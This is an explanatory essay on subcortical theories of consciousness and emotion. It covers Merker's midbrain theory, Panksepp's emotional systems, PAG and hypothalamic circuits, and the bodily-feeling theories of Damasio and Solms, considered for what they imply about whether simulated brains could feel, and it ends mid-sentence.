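The superior colliculus supplies the targets. Its layers contain maps of the space around the animal, stacked so that a sight, a sound and a touch from the same direction activate cells one above another. In cats, about 17 visual areas of the cortex send fibres to it, and pain signals reach it too. It also receives signals about eye position and balance, which help it discount the animal's own movements so that the mapped world stays still when the eyes move.

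Signals about needs come from the hypothalamus, which sends fibres to the deeper layers of the colliculus both directly and through the PAG just beneath them. Information about possible actions comes from the basal ganglia through the substantia nigra, a midbrain cell group that inhibits parts of the colliculus. All three kinds of signal therefore meet between the roof of the midbrain and the canal at its centre.

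Merker proposes that the zona incerta, a small region below the thalamus, selects among competing signals. By his count it connects with about 50 other structures, from the spinal cord to the olfactory bulb. A hub lets these structures compete using far fewer pathways. Linking $n$ structures to a hub in both directions takes $2n$ pathways, while linking each directly to all the others takes $n(n-1)$. For 50 structures, that is 100 instead of 2,450. Inside the zona incerta, where distances are short, cells connect densely and inhibit each other, so a strong signal can suppress weaker ones. The outcome then reaches the colliculus as a map of inhibition.

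Anatomists have documented many of these connections, but the zona incerta's role as arbiter is Merker's conjecture, and lesion studies offer little support for it. Rats with a damaged zona incerta show no conspicuous deficits. Monkeys with a damaged colliculus can still move their eyes onto targets, though they make a smaller variety of movements and are hard to distract. Merker expected mild effects like these because a well-organised system can keep working after it loses the part that directs it. But mild effects would also be expected if these structures were merely useful.

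### From blood gas to panic

Breathing shows how a bodily signal might come to be felt. The brainstem normally keeps oxygen and carbon dioxide in the blood within bounds by adjusting the breath, and people rarely notice. If something blocks the airway, carbon dioxide rises and breathing harder no longer brings it down. The person has to act, perhaps by pulling the obstruction away. The state of the blood now matters for where to look and how to move, so on Merker's theory it must enter the process that makes those choices. There it outweighs other needs, and the person feels it as panic and suffocation. The signal becomes conscious because the person must quickly decide what to do, and this requires no advanced thinking.

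Merker uses geometry to explain why somebody feels this panic. The midbrain's model of the world contains a model of the body, and the two share one set of coordinates with its origin in the modelled head, near the eyes. Everything else in the model lies in some direction from that origin, but the origin has no direction from itself, so it can never appear as one of the objects. Merker thinks experience has the same structure, in which things appear to a subject who is not among them.

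Merker also cites experiments in which people judge directions as if from a single point behind the bridge of the nose. We seem to look out through one opening in the face, although we have two eyes and no such opening. He takes this as a sign that the body and world we experience are the brain's model of them. Hunger and fear influence what happens at the centre of the model, and he identifies that centre with the position we occupy when conscious.

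On this theory, neither a simulated colliculus nor a simulated hypothalamus would have a point of view by itself, because a point of view requires combining all three kinds of information. But a builder might unintentionally supply what is missing, for instance by feeding artificial hunger signals into a simulated colliculus to make its choices more realistic.

Even if the midbrain works exactly as Merker describes, he still needs the premise that a system organised in this way has experiences, which is the most contestable step in his argument. A robot vacuum cleaner can map a room and its own place in it, choose the next patch to clean, and return to its dock when the battery runs low, but few people think it feels hungry. Merker could answer that the robot lacks a proper model of its body nested in a model of the world, but he would then have to explain why adding one would produce feeling.

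In *Insects join the consciousness fray*, Merker (2016) asks why a percept must be experienced to be useful, and calls this question the "central crux" of consciousness theory. He answers that combining needs, targets and actions saves energy. But an animal would save just as much energy if the same process ran without experience. *Pondering “consciousness”* (2025) raises the same objection to a family of theories that assign a function to conscious states and assume that the function is felt.

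Evidence about how the midbrain makes decisions cannot by itself show that the midbrain feels. Cortex-centred theories face the same problem, since a brain could presumably broadcast information widely without feeling anything. The problem is therefore no reason to prefer them to midbrain theories.

Other critics think Merker has explained something less than experience. Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, accepts that the midbrain is crucial for being awake but holds that experience seems to need the thalamus and cortex. *Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007) objects that Merker's definition of consciousness leaves out self-reflective thought, which makes his conclusion not very surprising. That objection has little bearing on welfare, because pain can be bad for an animal that does not reflect on it.

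### The Sprague effect

In 1966 James Sprague removed the visual areas at the back of one hemisphere in cats. The animals permanently stopped responding to visual stimuli on the opposite side. When Sprague then removed the superior colliculus on the side of the brain opposite the first lesion, the cats began to turn towards things in the half of space where they had seemed blind. A small cut through the fibres joining the two colliculi had the same effect.

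Merker attributes this to the indirect effects of the first lesion. Removing the cortex deprived the colliculus on that side of its cortical input and upset the balance of inhibition acting on it. Some of this inhibition came from the opposite substantia nigra, through the fibres joining the colliculi. The second lesion partly corrected the balance, so the surviving colliculus could work again.

Later research supports the idea that an intact midbrain structure had stopped working. *Interhemispheric visual competition after multisensory reversal of hemianopia* attributes the blindness partly to indirect disruption of undamaged circuits, especially in the colliculus. *Reversing Hemianopia by Multisensory Training Under Anesthesia* notes that only the colliculus's visual role fails, since the cats still turn towards sounds and touches. Researchers can also restore responses to sights without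 a second lesion by repeatedly presenting lights and sounds together.

The loss of an ability after cortical damage therefore does not prove that the cortex alone provided it. Similarly, when a laboratory cuts a simulated brain down to a fragment, removing one part can silence another or release it from inhibition.

Sprague's cats could turn towards moving things, as people with blindsight can, and approach them, but they still could not tell patterns apart. The Sprague effect therefore does not show that they regained visual experience. The cats also had an intact cortex on the other side, so we cannot tell from their behaviour what a midbrain can do alone.

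The human evidence is thin. *Cortical Visual Impairment in Childhood* describes an adult with a midbrain tumour who ignored things on the left until further damage to the opposite colliculus corrected the problem. The cat results may not fully apply to primates, because the primate colliculus relies more on the cortex for vision. It receives only about 10 percent of the fibres leaving the retina, and Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2024) conclude in *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus depends on visual cortex* that its visual activity depends on the cortex. A simulated human midbrain might therefore respond very little to visual input without a simulated cortex.

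### Extending the theory to insects

If experience depends on how a brain is organised, even a very small brain might have experiences. In 2007 Merker doubted that insect brains were organised in the right way. An ant's body can survive without its brain and still perform many of its usual movements, which suggested that insects control behaviour through separate clusters of cells along the body.

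Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, call this picture outdated. They point out that small lesions near the central complex, a structure in the middle of the insect brain, can abolish an insect's voluntary control of its behaviour. They then match the jobs in Merker's theory to parts of the insect brain:

| Job | Vertebrate brain | Insect brain |
|---|---|---|
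| Locating the moving animal in space | Superior colliculus | Central complex |
| Tracking bodily needs | Hypothalamus | Small clusters of modulatory neurons |
| Learning what matters | Parts of the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
| Choosing between actions | Basal ganglia | Competing circuits in the protocerebrum |

Insect and vertebrate brains look nothing alike, and Klein and Barron leave open whether these systems share an ancestor. They argue that if this processing gives vertebrates the capacity for experience, it should do the same for insects. A honeybee's brain has fewer than a million neurons and a human brain has 86 billion, but they think the number matters only if it limits what the circuits can do. Merker now accepts that insects are plausible candidates for experience. He estimates that about 164,000 picture elements could hold everything a person sees with one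 eye in black and white.

Klein and Barron do not attribute experience to every animal with a nervous system. They exclude the nematode worm *C. elegans* because it cannot locate objects around it, although it has a centralised nervous system and can learn. A hungry worm wanders at random, while a hungry ant or bee returns to places where it has found food. Klein and Barron also exclude box jellyfish, which hunt with well-developed eyes but have no central control. On this view, a simulated worm is a much weaker candidate for feeling than a simulated fruit fly.

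In *Insects*, the philosopher Christopher Hill (2016) disputes the claim about vertebrates from which the argument about insects starts. He argues that most of Merker's evidence shows only that the midbrain is necessary for consciousness. To show that it is sufficient, Merker needs subjects with little or no cortex, and Hill thinks the behaviour of children in that condition is too simple to settle the matter. Hill adds that the senses also come together outside the midbrain. For example, magnetic stimulation of the parietal cortex can disrupt the combining of sight and touch.

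The neuroscientist Brian Key rejects the midbrain premise in *Phenomenal consciousness in insects?* (2016). He holds that experience requires both "observer" networks, which represent what the brain's sensory networks are doing, and summaries of sensory information compact enough for working memory. Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insect consciousness*, reply that insects already compute such summaries and have feedback circuits that might count as observers. If Key means something like a brain within the brain, they say, his proposal only moves the problem to the inner observer. This reply weakens Key's test but does not support their own premise. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* sets a more demanding test, which requires layered circuits that predict the results of the brain's own processing. It concludes that fruit flies lack the necessary connections.

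Klein and Barron also cited scans of people waking from anaesthesia, in which consciousness returned as subcortical structures became active again. Allen-Hermanson (2016) objected that the scans also showed some activity in the cortex. Klein and Barron replied that this activity was almost entirely in the anterior cingulate, and that damage to one side of this area usually disturbs emotion without abolishing consciousness. The scans cannot show what a midbrain does without a cortex, because everyone scanned had one.

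Klein and Barron also say their claim is about the capacity for experience. Whether a particular brain actually has experiences may depend on other structures, and they only cautiously endorse the idea that humans can be conscious without a cortex. They take seriously a suggestion by Jon Mallatt and Todd Feinberg that the mammalian cortex took over functions that subcortical structures performed in earlier animals. If so, a complete insect brain might feel something while a mouse's midbrain, cut off from its cortex, felt nothing. A simulation of the whole insect brain could then be a greater welfare concern than a simulation of a much larger fragment of a mammal's brain.

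If insects have experiences, some are probably unpleasant, because needs are one corner of Merker's triangle and so bear on every decision the system makes. Klein and Barron think it obvious that insects feel pain in the basic sense of a sensation that protects the body from injury, just as any conscious animal would feel hunger. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) are more cautious. In *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, they review evidence on emotion, attention, prediction and sleep and conclude that there can still be no formal certainty about insect consciousness.

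Merker suggests looking for an insect version of the absence seizure, in which the insect would stay awake and perform automatic movements but lose its more flexible behaviour. Merker thinks finding one would come as close to demonstrating experience in insects as outside observation can. A sceptic could reply that the insect had lost only the ability to combine needs, targets and actions, and that this ability might never have involved experience.

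## Emotional circuits in the periaqueductal gray and hypothalamus

Merker's theory explains how the midbrain might weigh one need against another, but not why fear, anger and hunger differ. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp studied that question for nearly fifty years, mainly by stimulating or damaging small areas of animals' brains and by changing their brain chemistry with drugs. He concluded that all mammals share seven emotional systems, largely below the cortex, and that activity in these systems is felt. The evidence that these systems exist is much stronger than the evidence that their activity is felt.

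### Panksepp's seven systems

Panksepp wrote the systems' names in capitals to distinguish them from everyday words for emotions. *Affect before diagnosis* (White, 2026), which defends Panksepp's work to psychiatrists, divides the systems into four that draw an animal towards what it needs and three that protect it from harm. The table is based on Panksepp's own summaries. BNST stands for the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a small forebrain area that passes on signals from the amygdala, and CRF for the stress hormone corticotropin-releasing factor. The preoptic area is at the front of the hypothalamus.

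| System | Typical behaviour | Main route | Main transmitters and hormones |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Exploring, foraging, pursuing goals | Ventral tegmental area, nucleus accumbens, lateral hypothalamus, PAG | Dopamine, glutamate, opioids, orexin |
| LUST | Courtship and mating | Amygdala, BNST, preoptic area, ventromedial hypothalamus, PAG | Sex hormones, oxytocin, vasopressin |
| CARE | Feeding and protecting young | Anterior cingulate cortex, BNST, preoptic area, ventral tegmental area, PAG | Oxytocin, prolactin, dopamine, opioids |
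| PLAY | Chasing and wrestling | Inner parts of the thalamus, PAG | Opioids, glutamate, acetylcholine |
| FEAR | Freezing and flight | Amygdala, medial hypothalamus, dorsal PAG | Glutamate, CRF, cholecystokinin |
| RAGE | Attacking when blocked or restrained | Amygdala, BNST, medial hypothalamus, PAG | Substance P, glutamate, acetylcholine |
| PANIC/GRIEF | Crying out when separated from companions | Anterior cingulate cortex, BNST, preoptic area, inner thalamus, PAG | Glutamate and CRF increase it; opioids and oxytocin calm it |

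All seven routes include the PAG, so a simulated PAG would contain part of every system, including those for terror and distress, even if its builders wanted to study only one. The systems also share transmitters. Glutamate appears in five rows and opioids in four, so a builder could not remove a single emotion by leaving out one transmitter.

The systems extend into the cortex. Two of the routes pass through the anterior cingulate cortex, and *The German version of the brief affective neuroscience personality scales* describes all seven systems as running from the midbrain up to the medial frontal cortex. Panksepp claims that the lower parts generate the emotion and the cortex regulates it. The best support comes from studies of animals that have lost their cortex. Rats, for example, still play without it.

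### The columns of the PAG

*Freud's 1926 conjecture is confirmed* describes four columns that run the length of the PAG (dorsomedial, dorsolateral, lateral and ventrolateral) and notes that even the lamprey, a jawless fish, has a PAG with much the same connections. Researchers often group the first two columns as the dorsal PAG.

The effect of stimulating the PAG depends on the column. In rodents, electrical stimulation of the dorsolateral column causes freezing, flight, bulging eyes and a rise in heart rate and blood pressure, according to *The Dorsolateral Periaqueductal Gray and Its Role in Mediating Fear Learning*. This column also responds to signs of a predator, lack of oxygen and pain from the heart. Stimulating the ventral part of the PAG produces a more passive response, in which the animal withdraws and its blood pressure falls. *Autonomic neurosurgery* links both patterns to pain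 relief, which is why surgeons have long placed electrodes in the PAG of people with chronic nerve pain. The PAG also has a role beyond fear, since the lateral column contributes to hunting as well as active defence.

*Short-term synaptic dynamics in the ventrolateral and dorsomedial periaqueductal gray* cites recordings from complex fear tasks in which most ventrolateral neurons followed the probability of a threat more closely than they followed the animal's behaviour. This fits poorly with the classical account, which treats the columns of the PAG as relays that turn commands from higher brain regions into freezing or flight. If the PAG helps assess danger, a simulation of it would contain more than motor programs.

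### Whether the animal feels the current

Electrical stimulation can make a cat hiss or a rat run, but these reactions do not show that either animal feels anything. Panksepp therefore relied on how animals learn to respond to the stimulation. White reports that animals eagerly turn on stimulation of the positive systems when they can and immediately turn off stimulation of the negative ones. Researchers have also taught animals to fear a place by stimulating the dorsal PAG there instead of giving a painful shock. A reflex could not explain these learned behaviors, because the current itself does not trigger pressing a lever or avoiding a corner of a cage.

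White concludes that such behaviour can only come from built-in good and bad responses to the current. That may be right if "good" and "bad" describe what the animal will work for, but it does not follow that the animal feels them. An animal that presses a lever thousands of times might have an urge to press without any pleasure. Joseph LeDoux similarly distinguishes the circuits that control survival behaviour from the conscious feeling of fear.

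The PAG is also unnecessary for some behaviour of this kind. For *The effect of extensive mesencephalic central gray lesions*, a decades-old paper, Cox and Valenstein destroyed much of the PAG, then usually called the central gray. The animals still worked to stimulate the septum, a forebrain area, and still escaped unpleasant stimulation of the nearby tegmentum. An emulation without a PAG might therefore still have states that it seeks or avoids.

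People can describe what stimulation feels like, though few have had electrodes in the relevant places. Blaine Nashold and colleagues published the classic reports in 1969. Del-Ben and Graeff (2009) summarise these and similar cases in *Panic Disorder*. When surgeons stimulated the PAG in awake patients, the patients described terror, a sense of impending death and a desire to flee, and their hearts pounded. *Evidence That the Periaqueductal Gray Matter Mediates the Facilitation of Panic-Like Reactions* reports that one of Keiji Amano's patients said "somebody is now chasing me". In a later study by Green and colleagues of people with electrodes implanted to treat pain, two patients with dorsal electrodes felt anxious and nauseated and began to sweat.

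Stimulation close to the PAG can also change mood. In 1999, Bejjani and colleagues described a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease who became deeply depressed when current passed through a contact in the substantia nigra. Psychiatric Times' *Depression With an Uncommon Cause*, which retells the case, stresses that the depression was brief and reversible. *Stimulation dependent induction of fear and depression in deep brain stimulation* (Sabolek, Uttner and colleagues, 2009) reports on a 58-year-old man who felt severe fear whenever surgeons tested an electrode in his subthalamic nucleus, just above the midbrain. He later developed a major depression that ended abruptly when his doctors switched to another contact on the electrode.

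Simmons and Dashtipour (2015) tried to measure one such episode in *The Quantitative Measurement of Reversible Acute Depression after Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation*. Their patient became depressed within 90 seconds of stimulation. He scored 15 on a depression questionnaire before stimulation, 19 during it and 6 after it stopped. The rise was small compared with the later fall, so the scores alone are weak evidence, but the timing is hard to explain without the current.

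These reports are much better evidence of feeling than a rat's flight is, but they don't show where the feeling arises. Every patient had a cortex, and the stimulated areas send signals to it. According to Scientific American, cortex-centred theorists therefore argue that the fear or depression could result from activity in the cortex. An electrode also excites fibres that pass near its tip, so even the place where the effect starts is uncertain.

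White answers with the opposite experiment, in which Penfield and other surgeons stimulated the cortex of awake patients and mostly produced sensations, movements and memories. Stimulation below the cortex produces coherent emotions more reliably, and in animals it does so with less current. White argues that if the cortex generated emotion, stimulating it should produce emotion. But a feeling might require a pattern of activity across many cortical areas, which a signal from a subcortical hub could create even if a single electrode on the cortical surface could not. Subcortical stimulation might need less current only because the relevant fibres lie closer together there.

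In some of White's other cases, people's emotional expressions do not match their feelings. People with pseudobulbar affect, which can follow a stroke or motor neurone disease, may laugh uncontrollably while angry. Subthalamic stimulation has made some patients laugh with real amusement and others cry without feeling sad. White takes these cases as evidence that emotion arises below the cortex, but the crying shows only that the outward signs of emotion can arise there. Commands for crying in a simulated midbrain are therefore not enough to infer distress.

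Matthias Michel, who holds a cortex-centred view, says he would be "blown away" if somebody who had lost the sensation of pain through cortical damage regained it during subcortical stimulation, a result that would challenge his view.

### The threshold for escape

The circuit that controls the decision to run from a predator is among the best understood of these. In 2018 Dominic Evans, Vanessa Stempel and colleagues in Tiago Branco's laboratory showed mice a fast-growing dark shadow, like that of a diving bird. According to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Fright and flight* (2018), cells in the superior colliculus combine evidence about how serious the threat is, then excite cells in the dorsal PAG, which start the escape. This connection is weak and usually fails, so only strong, sustained activity in the colliculus gets through. By blocking the connection, the team confirmed that the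 threshold for escape depends on it.

The threshold for escape depends partly on the activity of inhibitory cells in the dorsal PAG. *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape* (Stempel, Evans and colleagues, 2024) reports that these cells fire about five times a second even without input, and so hold back the cells that drive escape. The team used light to activate or silence the inhibitory cells. Mice normally fled from a strong threat 88 percent of the time, but only 13 percent of the time when the cells were more active. When the cells were silenced, mice fled from a faint threat 78 percent of the time, up from 28 percent. The cells also help to end an escape. Mice often stopped before they reached shelter if the team activated the cells during the run, and often ran past it if the team silenced them.

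The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Primed to fire* (2026) describes newer recordings from the PAG's escape cells. These cells are silent while a mouse explores, but they need thousands of times less input to fire than cells in other brain areas. Each works almost like an on-off switch. Some fire even when the mouse stays put, and whether it runs depends on how many fire together.

Cells that are individually unreliable can together produce a dependable decision. Suppose that 100 cells fire independently and the mouse runs if at least 50 fire. If a threat gives each cell a 40 percent chance of firing, the mouse runs about 3 percent of the time. If the chance rises to 60 percent, it runs about 98 percent of the time. The real number required is unknown. Yaara Lefler, who led the recordings, and her colleagues suspect that hunger and experience change it. Behaviour does vary in this way. *Cognitive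 Control of Escape Behaviour* (Evans, Stempel and colleagues, 2019) reviews evidence that hungry crayfish flee less often and that animals with no shelter within reach tend to freeze.

An emulation of this circuit would need to reproduce the weak connection, the steady inhibition and the number of active cells. None of these obviously requires fear. The recordings also suggest that the PAG cells send the same command whether a threat is seen or heard. Any experience of being hunted by something in particular must get its content from the colliculus or elsewhere. The PAG could still contribute the sense of urgency, which is what patients describe most consistently when their PAG is stimulated.

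### A hypothalamic state that outlasts the fight

Escape is over in seconds, but anger can last long after its cause has gone. In male mice, a small region at the lower outer edge of the ventromedial hypothalamus contributes to this persistence. Stimulating one group of cells there triggers attack and silencing them prevents it, yet very few of the cells fire specifically during attacks. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) therefore examined the combined activity of the whole group.

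They fitted a model to recordings from mice that had met an intruder. The model compresses the activity of all the recorded cells into seven or eight numbers and predicts how these change from one frame of the recording to the next:

$$x_t = A x_{t-1} + V u_t + b$$

- $x_t$ is the list of numbers that describes the group's activity at frame $t$.
- $A$ is a matrix that determines how activity carries over from the previous frame.
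- $u_t$ is outside input, for which the team used the distance and angle to the other mouse, and $V$ sets its effect.
- $b$ is a constant push.

The model switches between a few versions of this equation as the encounter unfolds. Within each version, activity along some directions fades quickly and along others slowly. If $a_t$ is the level along one direction, then without input

$$a_t = \lambda a_{t-1}, \qquad \tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln |\lambda|}\right|$$

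where $\lambda$ is the fraction that survives each frame and $\tau$ is the time constant, the number of frames in which the level falls to about 37 percent.

In six mice, one direction had an estimated time constant of over 100 seconds, far longer than the rest. At 15 frames a second, 100 seconds is 1,500 frames, so $\lambda$ is about 0.9993. On a scale from 0 to 1, the level averaged 0.30 while mice sniffed the intruder, 0.66 while they mounted it to assert dominance and 0.82 while they attacked. With no further input, the time needed to fall from the attack level to the sniffing level is

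$$t = 100 \times \ln\left(\frac{0.82}{0.30}\right) \approx 101 \text{ seconds}$$

Activity along a direction with a 5-second time constant would fall by the same proportion in 5 seconds. Individual attacks lasted about 5 seconds on average, so the slow signal easily outlasts the gaps between them.

If $\lambda$ were exactly 1, the level would stay wherever the last input left it. Activity could then rest at any point along a line, an arrangement called a line attractor. In the mouse, the level slowly decays, so the line attractor is only approximate. When a second intruder arrived, activity jumped away from the line and soon returned to almost the same point on it. Mice with longer time constants spent more of their time attacking.

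A model can fit recordings of a slow signal from a region even if the region only receives that signal from elsewhere. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested whether the hypothalamus helps sustain the signal. Mice cannot fight with their heads fixed under a microscope, but the slow signal also appears when they watch others fight. The team found the five cells that contributed most to it in each mouse and, after removing the other mice, activated them with light for two seconds at a time. Each pulse raised the activity of the slow group, which had not fully faded when the next pulse came 20 seconds later. By the third pulse, the level had stopped rising. Activating five cells that contributed to the fast signal produced only a brief response. The hypothalamus therefore sustains at least part of the slow signal itself.

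The cells seem to sustain one another's activity, but ordinary fast synapses would be a fragile way to do it. In a simplified network of excitatory cells, the time constant is

$$\tau_n = \frac{\tau_s}{|1-w|}$$

where $\tau_s$ is how long the effect of each signal lasts and $w$ measures how strongly the network excites itself. If each effect lasts 0.1 seconds, a network time constant of 100 seconds requires $w$ to be 0.999, and a rise of just over 0.1 percent leads to runaway firing. If each effect lasts 20 seconds, $w$ can be 0.8, and a 5 percent increase only lengthens the time constant to 125 seconds. The network that best matched the mice combined slow signals with fast inhibition. Vinograd and colleagues think that neuropeptides, small protein-like signalling molecules such as oxytocin, may provide the slow signals.

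A map of synapses does not show how long such chemical effects last, so an emulation built from wiring alone might lose the aggressive state within seconds or get stuck in it. Even a small input error could matter, because under a constant input $c$ per frame, the level settles at $c/(1-\lambda)$. An error of 0.0005 per frame would eventually hold the slow direction at 0.75, between the levels for mounting and attack, but would raise the 5-second direction to only about 0.04.

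### An emotion or a control signal

Vinograd and colleagues call this an affective state. It resembles an emotion in that it grows with provocation, lasts after the intruder has gone and appears when a mouse only watches a fight. Nair and colleagues could also use it to tell a pause between attacks from a pause between bouts of sniffing, although the mice looked the same to a human observer. This means it reflects more than the mouse's movements.

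However, Nair and colleagues offer another interpretation, in which the signal accumulates evidence and triggers mounting at one level and attack at a higher one. They note that the same signal could serve both functions. Neither function shows that the mouse feels angry. Persistence and scalability alone cannot be enough for feeling, because the decay equation also describes water draining from a leaky tank, and a car's cruise control can contain a signal that builds up and persists while the car is below its set speed.

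The line attractor is not specific to aggression either. Nair and colleagues found a similar one in the same region when males mated, though it used largely different cells. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* describes another in female mice, which tracks their readiness to mate and appears and disappears with the reproductive cycle. Aggression can also outlast the activity of the cells that start it. In *Cell type-specific contributions to a persistent aggressive internal state in female Drosophila*, 30 seconds of stimulation left fruit flies aggressive for at least ten minutes, although the stimulated cells had stopped firing.

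As a candidate for sentience, the attractor lacks a clear valence. Its level indicates how aggressive the mouse is, but not whether the state is pleasant or unpleasant. Earlier experiments implicated the same region in mice's willingness to work for a chance to fight, so males may seek out this state. If they do, a simulated mouse held at a high level would not necessarily be suffering. Testing whether living mice act to raise or lower the signal would help, though even a simple artificial agent can have such preferences. When Vinograd and colleagues raised the signal directly, the mice's behaviour did not obviously change, so nobody could tell from watching them whether they felt any different.

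The attractor is best understood as a control signal that might form part of an emotion. Panksepp held that the feeling belongs to the whole circuit that organises an emotional response, from the hypothalamus down to the PAG. A simulated attractor alone would be a poor candidate for feeling. But if a builder connected it to a working PAG, so that the model could produce an attack, they would have reproduced much of what Panksepp called RAGE.

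## Feeling as regulation of bodily needs

Bodily needs have a clearer valence than the aggression signal in the mouse hypothalamus. Homeostasis keeps an animal's temperature, water, oxygen and energy within the limits it needs to survive. Drifting towards a limit is bad for the animal, and moving back is good for it. The neurologist Antonio Damasio and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms have each built a theory of feeling on this fact. Damasio's theory concerns how the brain maps the body, while Solms's concerns how the brain chooses between needs when it is unsure how to meet them. Solms and his colleagues are developing a computer program that they think could meet his theory's conditions for feeling.

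### Damasio's maps of the body

In *The nature of feelings*, Damasio and Carvalho (2013) define feelings as mental experiences of body states and distinguish a feeling from the bodily reaction that goes with it. When the blood becomes too concentrated, for example, the mouth dries and the body produces less urine. These changes happen automatically, and thirst is the experience of that body state.

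Since feelings describe the body, Damasio and Carvalho look for the source of feelings in brain regions that contain maps of the body. Signals reach these maps by two main routes. The vagus nerve carries signals from the heart, lungs and gut to the nucleus of the solitary tract, in the medulla, and the spinal cord carries signals about temperature, pain, injury and blood gases. Both routes lead on to the parabrachial nucleus and the PAG. Damasio and Carvalho think these are the lowest places where the brain can form a single map of the whole body, and that feeling probably begins there. The amygdala and the dopamine cell groups help to produce the body's reactions, but they don't seem to contain such maps, so on this account they are less likely to be sources of feeling.

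The cortex maps the body again, mainly in the insula, a fold hidden in the side of each hemisphere. Damasio thinks this second map plays a supporting role, adding detail, allowing finer control of the body's responses, and connecting feelings with memory, language and reasoning. People with damage to one insula become worse at judging heat and pain, but Damasio, Damasio and Tranel argue in *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula* that basic feelings survive even the loss of both insulae.

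Damasio and Carvalho also cite the comas that follow brainstem damage, but cortex-centred theories predict these too. In Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body*, Damasio accepts that very large cortical lesions also impair consciousness.

A more serious difficulty is that the brain can map the body without producing any feeling. It regulates heart rate and hormones all day, mostly unnoticed. Damasio and Carvalho acknowledge that a map must meet further conditions to produce feeling, and that nobody has fully identified them. They suggest that these include signal strength and level of wakefulness. A laboratory could therefore simulate an accurate body map in the parabrachial nucleus and still not know whether the simulation produced feeling.

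In *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, Singer and Damasio (2025) try to explain bodily feeling partly by how signals travel through the nerves. About 80 percent of the fibres in the vagus nerve lack myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up signals in other fibres. Chemicals in the surrounding tissue can therefore affect these fibres along their whole length, and neighbouring fibres may influence each other electrically. Singer and Damasio think this slow, continuous interaction between body and nerves makes bodily feeling possible, and that current AI captures it poorly.

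An emulation that treated each fibre as a wire, either firing or silent, would omit the mixing. But Singer and Damasio accept that digital machines can sometimes imitate continuous signals with a lot of computation. A sufficiently detailed emulation might therefore include these signals, unless feeling depends on real chemicals touching real nerves.

### Solms's theory step by step

Solms starts from much the same anatomy but looks for an operation in the brain that a computer might also perform. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (2019), he says that homeostasis alone is not enough for feeling. Thermostats regulate temperature, and people's bodies regulate blood pressure without their noticing. He thinks feeling arises when several needs compete and the automatic responses stop working.

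Solms's theory begins with the claim that meeting one need cannot make up for neglecting another. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) imagine an animal in a burning building that scores 8 out of 10 for overheating and 8 out of 10 for suffocation. If its brain added these into a total need of 16 out of 20, the animal could lower the total by moving away from the flames, and then suffocate. The brain therefore has to track each need as a separate kind of quantity. Solms thinks this may be why hunger and thirst feel different from each other, and not just stronger or weaker.

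Solms adopts Merker's account, in which the midbrain gives one need priority based on both its urgency and the opportunity to meet it. A lecturer, for example, may not notice a full bladder until the lecture ends, unless the need becomes acute.

The animal then has to satisfy the chosen need. If a reflex or habit will do, no feeling is necessary. Otherwise, the animal has to try something and keep checking whether it is working. Solms identifies feeling with changes in the animal's confidence that the need will be met. Falling confidence is unpleasant, and rising confidence is pleasant. As the animal learns a reliable response, its uncertainty shrinks and the feeling fades.

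Solms argues that feeling is a better starting point than vision for explaining consciousness, because people can process sights without being aware of them, but nobody can have a feeling they do not feel. This follows from the meaning of "feeling" and doesn't show which brain processes are feelings. As with Merker's theory, an unfelt signal might serve the same function. Solms accepts that evolution might have found such a solution, but replies that many vertebrates use legs even though animals can move about without them. This is a fair defence of a theory about vertebrates, but it is less helpful for judging whether a computer program has feelings.

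### The mathematics of confidence

The theory uses the free energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, on which a brain constantly predicts its own sensory signals and then acts, or revises its predictions, to reduce the errors. For a single signal, Solms's equations amount to

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\omega e^2 - \ln \omega\right), \qquad \frac{d\omega}{dt} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\omega} - e^2\right)$$

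- $e$ is the prediction error, the difference between the actual signal and the predicted one.
- $\omega$ is precision, the weight that the brain gives to this error.
- $F$ is free energy, which the brain tries to keep low.

The precision $\omega$ settles at $1/e^2$, where $e$ is the typical size of the error. If errors are typically 0.5, it settles at 4, and if they grow to 2, it falls to 0.25. Solms calls the adjustment of $\omega$ "affect". But satellite navigation software can also give less weight to a signal that has become unreliable, so the equation cannot be enough for feeling without the competing needs.

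In *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, Joffily and Coricelli (2013) proposed that valence is $-dF/dt$, the rate at which free energy falls. By this definition, a state is good when free energy is falling and bad when it is rising, so a starving animal could feel good while its prospects were improving.

To choose what to do, an animal has to estimate how each possible plan would turn out. A plan's score is its expected free energy:

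$$G(\pi) = D_{KL}\big[q(o|\pi)\,\|\,P(o|C)\big] + E_{q(s|\pi)}\big[H[P(o|s)]\big]$$

The scores then determine how likely the animal is to follow each plan:

$$P(\pi) = \frac{e^{-\gamma G(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'} e^{-\gamma G(\pi')}}$$

- $\pi$ is a plan, a sequence of one or more actions, and $\pi'$ stands for each available plan in turn.
- $s$ is the true state of the body and world, and $o$ is what the animal observes.
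- $q(o|\pi)$ and $q(s|\pi)$ are the observations and states it predicts if it follows the plan.
- $C$ stands for its preferences, and $P(o|C)$ is how often it "expects" each observation if all goes well.
- $D_{KL}$ measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. This term is the risk.
- $P(o|s)$ is the chance of each observation in a given state, $H$ measures how unpredictable the observation is, and $E$ is an average over the predicted states. This term is the ambiguity.
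- $\gamma$ is the precision of the plans, which *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* describes as the animal's confidence in its beliefs about them.

Suppose that a hungry, thirsty animal can walk to a river or stay in an orchard. It prefers each need to be met with probability 0.9. At the river, it expects a 60 percent chance of enough water and a 60 percent chance of enough food. In the orchard, food is certain but the chance of water is only 20 percent. If the animal reads its own body perfectly, the ambiguity is zero. For a need that will be met with probability $p$, the risk is

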